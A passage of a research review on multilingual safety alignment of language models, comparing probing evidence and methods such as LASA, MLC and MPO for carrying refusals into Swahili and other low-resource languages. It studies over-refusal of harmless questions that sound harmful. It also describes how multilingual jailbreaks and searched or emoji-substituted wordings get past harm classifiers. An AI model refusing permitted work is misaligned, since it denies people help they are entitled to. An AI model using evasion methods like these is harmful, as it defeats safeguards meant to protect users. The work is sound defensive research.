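Aziz and colleagues' results and Balani and Panda's are more compatible than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both teams found that English or other high-resource data can be used to separate plainly harmful prompts from everyday ones in Swahili and Amharic. A model that still answers the plainly harmful prompts isn't using a difference already present in its hidden states. This part of the failure-to-act account holds despite the criticism, provided that the model gives real answers and not garbled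 text.

Balani and Panda's results instead make it unclear what the difference consists of. The hidden state may encode that a Swahili prompt is about poison, but not whether the user wants to poison someone or treat a patient. A model could refuse every plainly harmful request using a signal for the subject alone. But a remedy based on that signal would also refuse nurses and journalists who ask about poison, and a test with everyday instructions would not reveal this.

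There is evidence that weaker recognition and a failure to act can occur together. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that the harmfulness direction was shared across languages, but the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts was 37.4 units in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. A probe was also about 7 points more accurate in English. Yet pushing along the harmfulness direction restored many refusals in Indian languages without making the model refuse most of the matched harmless prompts.

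This is better evidence that models fail to act on harm they recognise than a high AUROC with easy negatives would be. However, the languages were major Indian ones, so the result may not extend to Amharic or Twi, which a model may understand much less well.

Aziz and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Oppong and colleagues'. One group found that harmful Swahili prompts score above harmless ones on average, and the other found that they score below, in the same model and along nearly the same direction. Only a difference in the prompts could explain this. Checking would take little effort, by repeating Oppong and colleagues' measurements with the same safe prompts in every language.

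### One experiment for all three claims

The obvious place to start is Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic, since all three teams have results for that model in those languages. Native speakers would write groups of three prompts: a harmful request, a harmless one on the same subject and in the same form, and an everyday instruction. Translators would translate every group into English, so that the harmful and harmless averages came from the same prompts in English and the original language. The researchers would keep some groups, including their English versions, out of probe training.

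Researchers would also need to know whether the model understood each prompt. They could ask it to state the user's goal in English and have native speakers check the result. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested understanding and classified answers on separate outputs, so it could relate the two only at the level of models and languages. Testing both on the same prompts would let researchers exclude any the model didn't understand. Native speakers would then sort the model's answers into refusals, harmful help and unusable text.

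The decisive prompts are the harmful ones that the model understood and helped with. Researchers would test whether probes can separate these from matched harmless prompts, training one probe on English and another on the target language. They would read the hidden states at the end of the request and again after the formatting tokens.

| English-trained probe | Target-language probe | Most likely explanation |
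|---|---|---|
| Separates the pairs | Separates the pairs | The model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it |
| Near chance | Separates the pairs | The model represents the harm, but not along the English direction |
| Near chance | Near chance | The model doesn't represent the harm in a form that a probe can read |

Adding the harmfulness direction would then test the explanation in the first row. If the model then refused the harmful prompts but not their matched harmless counterparts, recalibration would be a realistic remedy. If it refused both, the direction would be tracking the subject or wording rather than harm.

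Researchers can't separate the effects of resource level and token splitting with only two languages. They would need around 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Including languages that have plenty of text but a high token count, such as Hindi, would help.

The target-language probe also needs to be compared with a word-based classifier, because Schwarz's did almost as well as the probes on matched English pairs. If such a classifier did as well as the probe in Swahili, the probe's success might show only that the hidden states preserve the wording, not that the model had recognised the harm.

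## Can safety training be tied to meaning instead of language?

The direct way to get a model to refuse harmful requests in Swahili is to train it on Swahili refusals. In 2023, Deng and colleagues proposed a cheap way to do this, called Self-Defence. A chat model writes harmful and harmless examples in English and translates them, and developers then fine-tune the model on the mixture. A larger share of safety examples made the model safer but worse at ordinary tasks.

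*MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) makes the training examples harder. While the model processes a jailbreak, an algorithm alters its hidden states to push it towards a harmful answer, and the model has to learn to refuse anyway. The researchers also include ordinary chat examples to keep the model useful.

Both approaches need safety data in many languages, and a little machine-translated data may not be enough. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 English preference pairs into each of six languages and trained Llama-3.1-8B on all of them with DPO. Attack success on MultiJail fell from 49.5% to 22.9% in Bengali but only from 37.8% to 37.1% in Swahili. They blame noisy translations. Neuwinger and colleagues got much better results with a larger dataset in 44 languages.

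Training on translated answers can also make models less capable or less safe in English. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained two models with SDRRL, an earlier method that uses a model's own English answers and their translations. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the English MMLU exam fell from 76.4% to 31.6%. Gemma-2-9B's attack success rate on English MultiJail prompts rose from 1.3% to 33.7%. SDRRL's developers might have tuned it better, but a method meant to transfer a model's English ability to other languages shouldn't make the model this much worse in English.

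*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* trains only on questions, 2,800 in each of ten languages, so it needs no translated answers. But the questions come from XSafety, whose creators had professionals proofread the machine translations twice, a step few developers would pay for in Hausa or Igbo.

### Answering with a harm signal

Yang and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to refuse in Swahili with no Swahili safety data at all. Their method, LASA (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment), has three steps:

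1. Find the semantic bottleneck, the middle layer where prompts group most strongly by meaning.
2. Freeze the chat model and train a small classifier to label prompts harmful or harmless from their hidden states at that layer.
3. Train the chat model to answer with the classifier's signal as an extra input.

The signal is a number in the equations, but in practice the model receives it as a sentence. If the classifier flags a prompt, the system inserts an English note before the answer, stating that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers normally.

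The third step adapts KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a training method that learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. KTO measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began, then subtracts a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall. It squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes this number up for desirable answers and down for undesirable ones. LASA's change is that both probabilities depend on the classifier's signal as well as on the prompt:

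$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\omega(w)\,\sigma\!\left(\lambda\left(\log\frac{P_\Theta(y\mid x,s)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,s)} - k\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $s$ the signal and $k$ the baseline. $P_\Theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $P_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model. The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharply the loss reacts, and $\omega(w)$ is a weight that depends on the answer's label $w$. Since training minimises the loss, the weight must be negative for desirable answers and positive for undesirable ones.

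Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, $k$ is 0 and a refusal has a weight of −1. Before training, the two probabilities are equal, so the logarithm is 0 and the loss is −0.5. If the refusal becomes 2.7 times as probable, the logarithm is about 1 and the loss falls to −0.73.

### LASA's results in ten languages

Yang and colleagues trained only on English, Chinese and Korean, then tested in those and seven other languages. The table gives attack success rates. The overall figure is the mean of the rates on MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, each averaged over all ten languages.

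| Model and training | MultiJail | HarmBench | Overall | Swahili, MultiJail / HarmBench | Bengali, MultiJail / HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 21.0% | 28.4% | 24.7% | 46% / 58% | 39% / 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KTO | 3.4% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 19% / 25% | 9% / 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LASA | 1.7% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 8% / 16% | 5% / 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 12.5% | 25.1% | 18.8% | 56% / 86% | 27% / 52% |
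| Qwen2.5-7B, KTO | 7.8% | 13.5% | 10.7% | 57% / 73% | 11% / 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LASA | 2.5% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 13% / 25% | 5% / 16% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of Llama's fall from 24.7% to 2.8%, since KTO alone, in the same three languages, reached 4.4%. LASA's advantage over KTO is larger in Qwen, where KTO barely changed the MultiJail rate in Swahili.

Almost all the published rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language in each benchmark. On that assumption, Llama gave 88 harmful answers after KTO and 56 after LASA, and Swahili accounts for 20 of the 32 that LASA prevented. In Qwen, Swahili accounts for 92 of the 132 prevented. LASA's worse result for Llama in Bengali on HarmBench, 17% compared with 15%, is a difference of two prompts and could easily be chance.

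Much of the benefit is in Swahili, so the accuracy of the Swahili scores matters. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with human judgements on 96.5% of a sample of Llama's answers overall but on only 80% of those in Swahili, or about 16 of 20. It had to label each answer "safe" or "unsafe", so garbled but harmless text would count as safe. One of the Swahili refusals that Yang and colleagues present as a success for Qwen translates as "Sorry, I don't know what to ask for before." Some of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from unusable text.

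The evidence that the middle layer matters is better. When Yang and colleagues attached the classifier to Llama's last layer instead, average attack success was 8.0%, higher than with KTO and no classifier. Replacing KTO in the third step with supervised fine-tuning or with ORPO, another preference method, made little difference (4.0% and 2.9%). The choice of translator hardly mattered either.

The LASA experiments included no test of the classifier and its warning on a model that had skipped the third step, the final round of training. They also included no comparison between LASA and a KTO-trained model that blocks every prompt the classifier flags. So it is unclear how much the final round adds to a middle-layer detector like OmniGuard. If blocking worked as well, an operator could avoid retraining the chat model.

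### Harmless prompts and attacks on the classifier

Yang and colleagues don't report how often LASA refuses harmless prompts. They tested general knowledge, maths and conversation, and most scores stayed about the same or rose. A model that had started refusing everyday requests would probably have done worse. But none of these tests includes harmless questions that sound harmful, such as a nurse's question about poison, and they deliberately limited their study to prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

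This is a serious omission, because the classifier may have trouble with such questions, as Balani and Panda's English-trained probe did in Swahili. They used a later layer position and a different classifier, so LASA might do better. If it doesn't, it will instruct the model to refuse each harmless question that its classifier wrongly flags.

The tests also leave out attacks aimed at the classifier. Anyone with a copy of the model and classifier could search for wordings that keep a harmful request's meaning but are classified as harmless. The tests use plainly worded requests, without even ordinary jailbreak techniques such as role-play.

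One test of LASA replaced some of the words in harmful prompts with emoji. When the emoji closely matched the original words, LASA reduced attack success from 29% to 3%. When the model had to infer the meaning, LASA reduced it only from 33% to 11%, while ORPO without a classifier reached 4%. One possible reason is that LASA trains the model to refuse after a warning from the classifier. If the classifier misses a harmful prompt, the model gets no warning and may be less likely to refuse on its own.

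### Making translations point the same way

LASA uses a shared representation that the model already has. Bu and colleagues instead change the model so that translations of a prompt have more similar representations. They add a multilingual consistency loss (MLC) to ordinary English safety training. Each training example needs a safe and an unsafe answer in English, and translations of the prompt but not of the answers.

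For each prompt, they take the hidden state of its last token in all ten training languages. A small trainable layer maps each one to a new vector, which they scale to length 1. They then set the ten vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns extend along each of several perpendicular directions. If every column lies on the same line, only the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is above zero. The loss falls as $\sigma_1$ grows relative to the others:

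$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

For two languages whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the singular values are 1.26 and 0.63. With a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the loss is 0.43. If training makes the two vectors identical, the singular values become 1.41 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.22.

Unlike MLJailDe's contrastive loss, this formula has no term that pushes different prompts apart. Its value would be just as low if every prompt in every language had the same vector. Only the English safety training counteracts this, and every pair in it ranks a safe answer above an unsafe one, so it does little to keep harmless requests separate. Bu and colleagues measure general ability with multiple-choice exams, which don't show whether the model refuses the nurse's question.

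MLC had a large effect on answers to harmful prompts. The next table gives the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that GPT-4o classified as safe, with 180 prompts per language.

| Training | English | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 93.3% | 6.1% | 12.2% | 59.6% |
| English DPO | 99.4% | 7.2% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
| English DPO with MLC | 99.4% | 92.8% | 97.2% | 95.9% |

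English preference training barely helped in Swahili by itself, but adding nothing more than translated prompts brought Swahili close to English.

Bu and colleagues also tested five MultiJail languages left out of training: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. Attack success on Qwen fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with English DPO and to 0.5% with MLC. But the model was already fairly safe in these languages, and only Javanese is low-resource by MultiJail's definition. The two hardest MultiJail languages, Swahili and Bengali, were in the training data. LASA's test on unseen languages was harder because it left both out.

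MLC's effect on general ability differed between models. Gemma's average score on a multilingual exam rose from 49.3% to 54.6%, while Qwen's fell from 55.2% to 52.7%. Neither model's score on the English exam changed much. Qwen's multilingual score may have fallen because Bu and colleagues apply MLC to the last layer by default. When they applied it to middle-to-late layers instead, Qwen's multilingual scores improved, but its answers became less consistently safe.

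LASA's best layer was in the middle, but this is compatible with Bu and colleagues' result. LASA's classifier only reads hidden states, so it works best where translations already lie close together. MLC changes the hidden states, and a change near the output affects the answer more directly.

### Reward gaps and trained safety prompts

Zhao, Hu and colleagues don't align hidden states across languages. Their method, MPO (Multilingual reward gaP Optimization), aligns how strongly a model prefers safe answers to unsafe ones. For a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, they define the reward gap as

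$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log P(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log P(y_l\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. On average, each token of the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times as probable as each token of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. Attack success on the same prompts was 9% in English and 57% in Swahili.

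MPO trains the model to match the gap in each target language to the original model's English gap for the same example:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\,RG^{\text{target}} - RG^{\text{English}}\right)^2\right]$$

The constant $\beta$ scales the target-language gap. A second term keeps the model's English hidden states close to their original values. Without this second term, attacks succeeded slightly less often, but the model gave worse answers in ordinary multilingual conversations.

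MPO needs both kinds of answer in every target language, but it worked better than DPO when trained on the same 700 pairs (the 100 English originals and their 600 translations). MPO cut Llama's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO cut it to 14.7%. In Swahili, where DPO had hardly helped, MPO cut the rate to 10.8%.

MPO transfers less well to languages without training data. When Yang and colleagues used it to train models on English, Chinese and Korean, 28% of Swahili MultiJail attacks still worked on Llama and 46% on Qwen. In Bu and colleagues' test on five unseen languages, Qwen had an attack success rate of 3.6% with either MPO or English DPO.

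Bu and colleagues' results for MPO also show that a low attack success rate can be misleading. After Qwen was trained with MPO in Swahili and nine other languages, only 0.3% of Swahili MultiJail attacks on it succeeded, but only 4.4% of its Swahili answers on their other test were safe. The MultiJail judge had a separate label for garbled or irrelevant answers, while the other judge gave each answer a score. Qwen probably gave many unusable answers in Swahili, which counted as failed attacks on MultiJail and got low scores on the other test.

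In *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) leave the chat model unchanged and train a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that the system puts before the user's text. These vectors need not match any real words. Their method, MCD, moves harmful prompts towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. For each language in turn, it also reduces the distance between a prompt's hidden state in that language and the average hidden state of its translations.

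MCD was trained on English, Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish. For the open model OpenChat-3.5, the average attack success rate on a set of 100 harmful questions was 55.6% with no safety prompt, 28.2% with one written in English and 7.6% with MCD. A soft prompt trained on mixed-language data without MCD's alignment steps reached 12.0%, so the multilingual data provided most of the improvement. On AdvBench, a third of the Greek attacks still worked against MCD.

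The table compares attack success rates in languages left out of training. The rates for LASA and for MPO in the same test are averages over both benchmarks, calculated from the results for each language.

| Method | What it aligns | Data needed in each training language | Languages left out | Attack success in those languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASA | Answers with a middle-layer harm signal | Prompts and answers | Arabic, Bengali, Italian, Javanese, Swahili, Thai, Vietnamese | 25.4% to 3.9% (Llama) |
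| MPO, tested by Yang and colleagues | Preference for safe answers | Prompts, safe answers and unsafe answers | The same seven | 25.4% to 8.0% (Llama) |
| MLC | Hidden states of translated prompts | Prompts, with answers in English only | Italian, Javanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese | 8.1% to 0.5% (Qwen) |
| MPO, tested by Bu and colleagues | Preference for safe answers | Prompts, safe answers and unsafe answers | The same five | 8.1% to 3.6% (Qwen) |
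| MCD | Hidden states after a trained safety prompt | Harmful and harmless prompts | Arabic, Italian | Li and colleagues report strong transfer |

In Llama, ordinary KTO reached 5.8% on LASA's seven languages, so LASA's advantage is about 2 points. The table can't be used to rank LASA against MLC because they differ in model, test and, most importantly, whether the training data included Swahili and Bengali.

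*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) proposes a way to bring other languages closer to English that uses less computation. The method uses a small number of examples to calculate a change to the model's weights that maps harmful queries in low-resource languages onto the internal patterns of safe English behaviour. The calculation has an exact solution, so it doesn't require gradual training.

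### Copying English mistakes

These methods mostly use English as the standard for other languages. If the model's behaviour in English is wrong, successfully aligning other languages to it could copy the mistake into them. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 8 of 100 harmless medical questions in English but only 3 of their Swahili translations. Perfect alignment to English would raise the number of wrong refusals in Swahili from 3 to 8.

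Zhao, Hu and colleagues came close to measuring this when they replaced English as MPO's source language. The table gives Llama's attack success rates on MultiJail.

| Source of the reward gap | English prompts | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no MPO | 14.6% | 31.9% |
| English | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Arabic | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| Swahili | 20.6% | 44.5% |
| Bengali | 35.6% | 58.2% |

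Using Swahili or Bengali as the source language made the model less safe even in English, so a weak source language can reduce safety in other languages. The experiment doesn't show whether particular English mistakes spread, but MPO has no mechanism for distinguishing correct English preferences from mistaken ones. Bu and colleagues similarly found that MLC helped less when the underlying English training was weaker.

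Measures of consistency can hide mistakes that a model repeats across languages. Bu and colleagues count how often a model's answers to the same prompt in different languages agree on safety. MLC raised this agreement from 0.50 to 0.97 in Qwen, but a model that made the same mistake in all ten languages would score a perfect 1.

Aligning the middle layers may also make it harder for a model to tell output languages apart, according to *AlignX* (2025), which describes a method for improving multilingual models in general. To counter this, *AlignX* adds a training task in which the model has to recognise whether two sentences are in the same language. In LASA, the note to the model includes an explicit instruction to refuse in the user's language.

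Cultural assumptions are harder to detect than wrong refusals. Zhao, Hu and colleagues justify using English as the source by arguing that safety guidelines are universal, citing the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. That argument is reasonable for requests for help building a bomb, but less convincing for insults, religion or political speech, where laws and views of harm vary from place to place. A model aligned to English might refuse something that is acceptable locally, or miss a local slur that its English training never covered.

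Oppong and colleagues argue that English-centred safety training poorly captures local ways of expressing harm. But their evidence comes from existing models, and they didn't compare models before and after multilingual alignment. The main tests of LASA, MLC and MPO can't fill this gap because they use prompts translated from English. Bu and colleagues even instructed their judge to reward "globally acceptable values".

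To measure how often alignment overrides local cultural standards, researchers could have native speakers write harmful and harmless prompts and label them by those standards. They would then test a model on the prompts and their English translations, before and after alignment. If the model originally handled a prompt correctly in the local language but wrongly in English, and then made the English mistake in the local language after alignment, the training would have copied the error.
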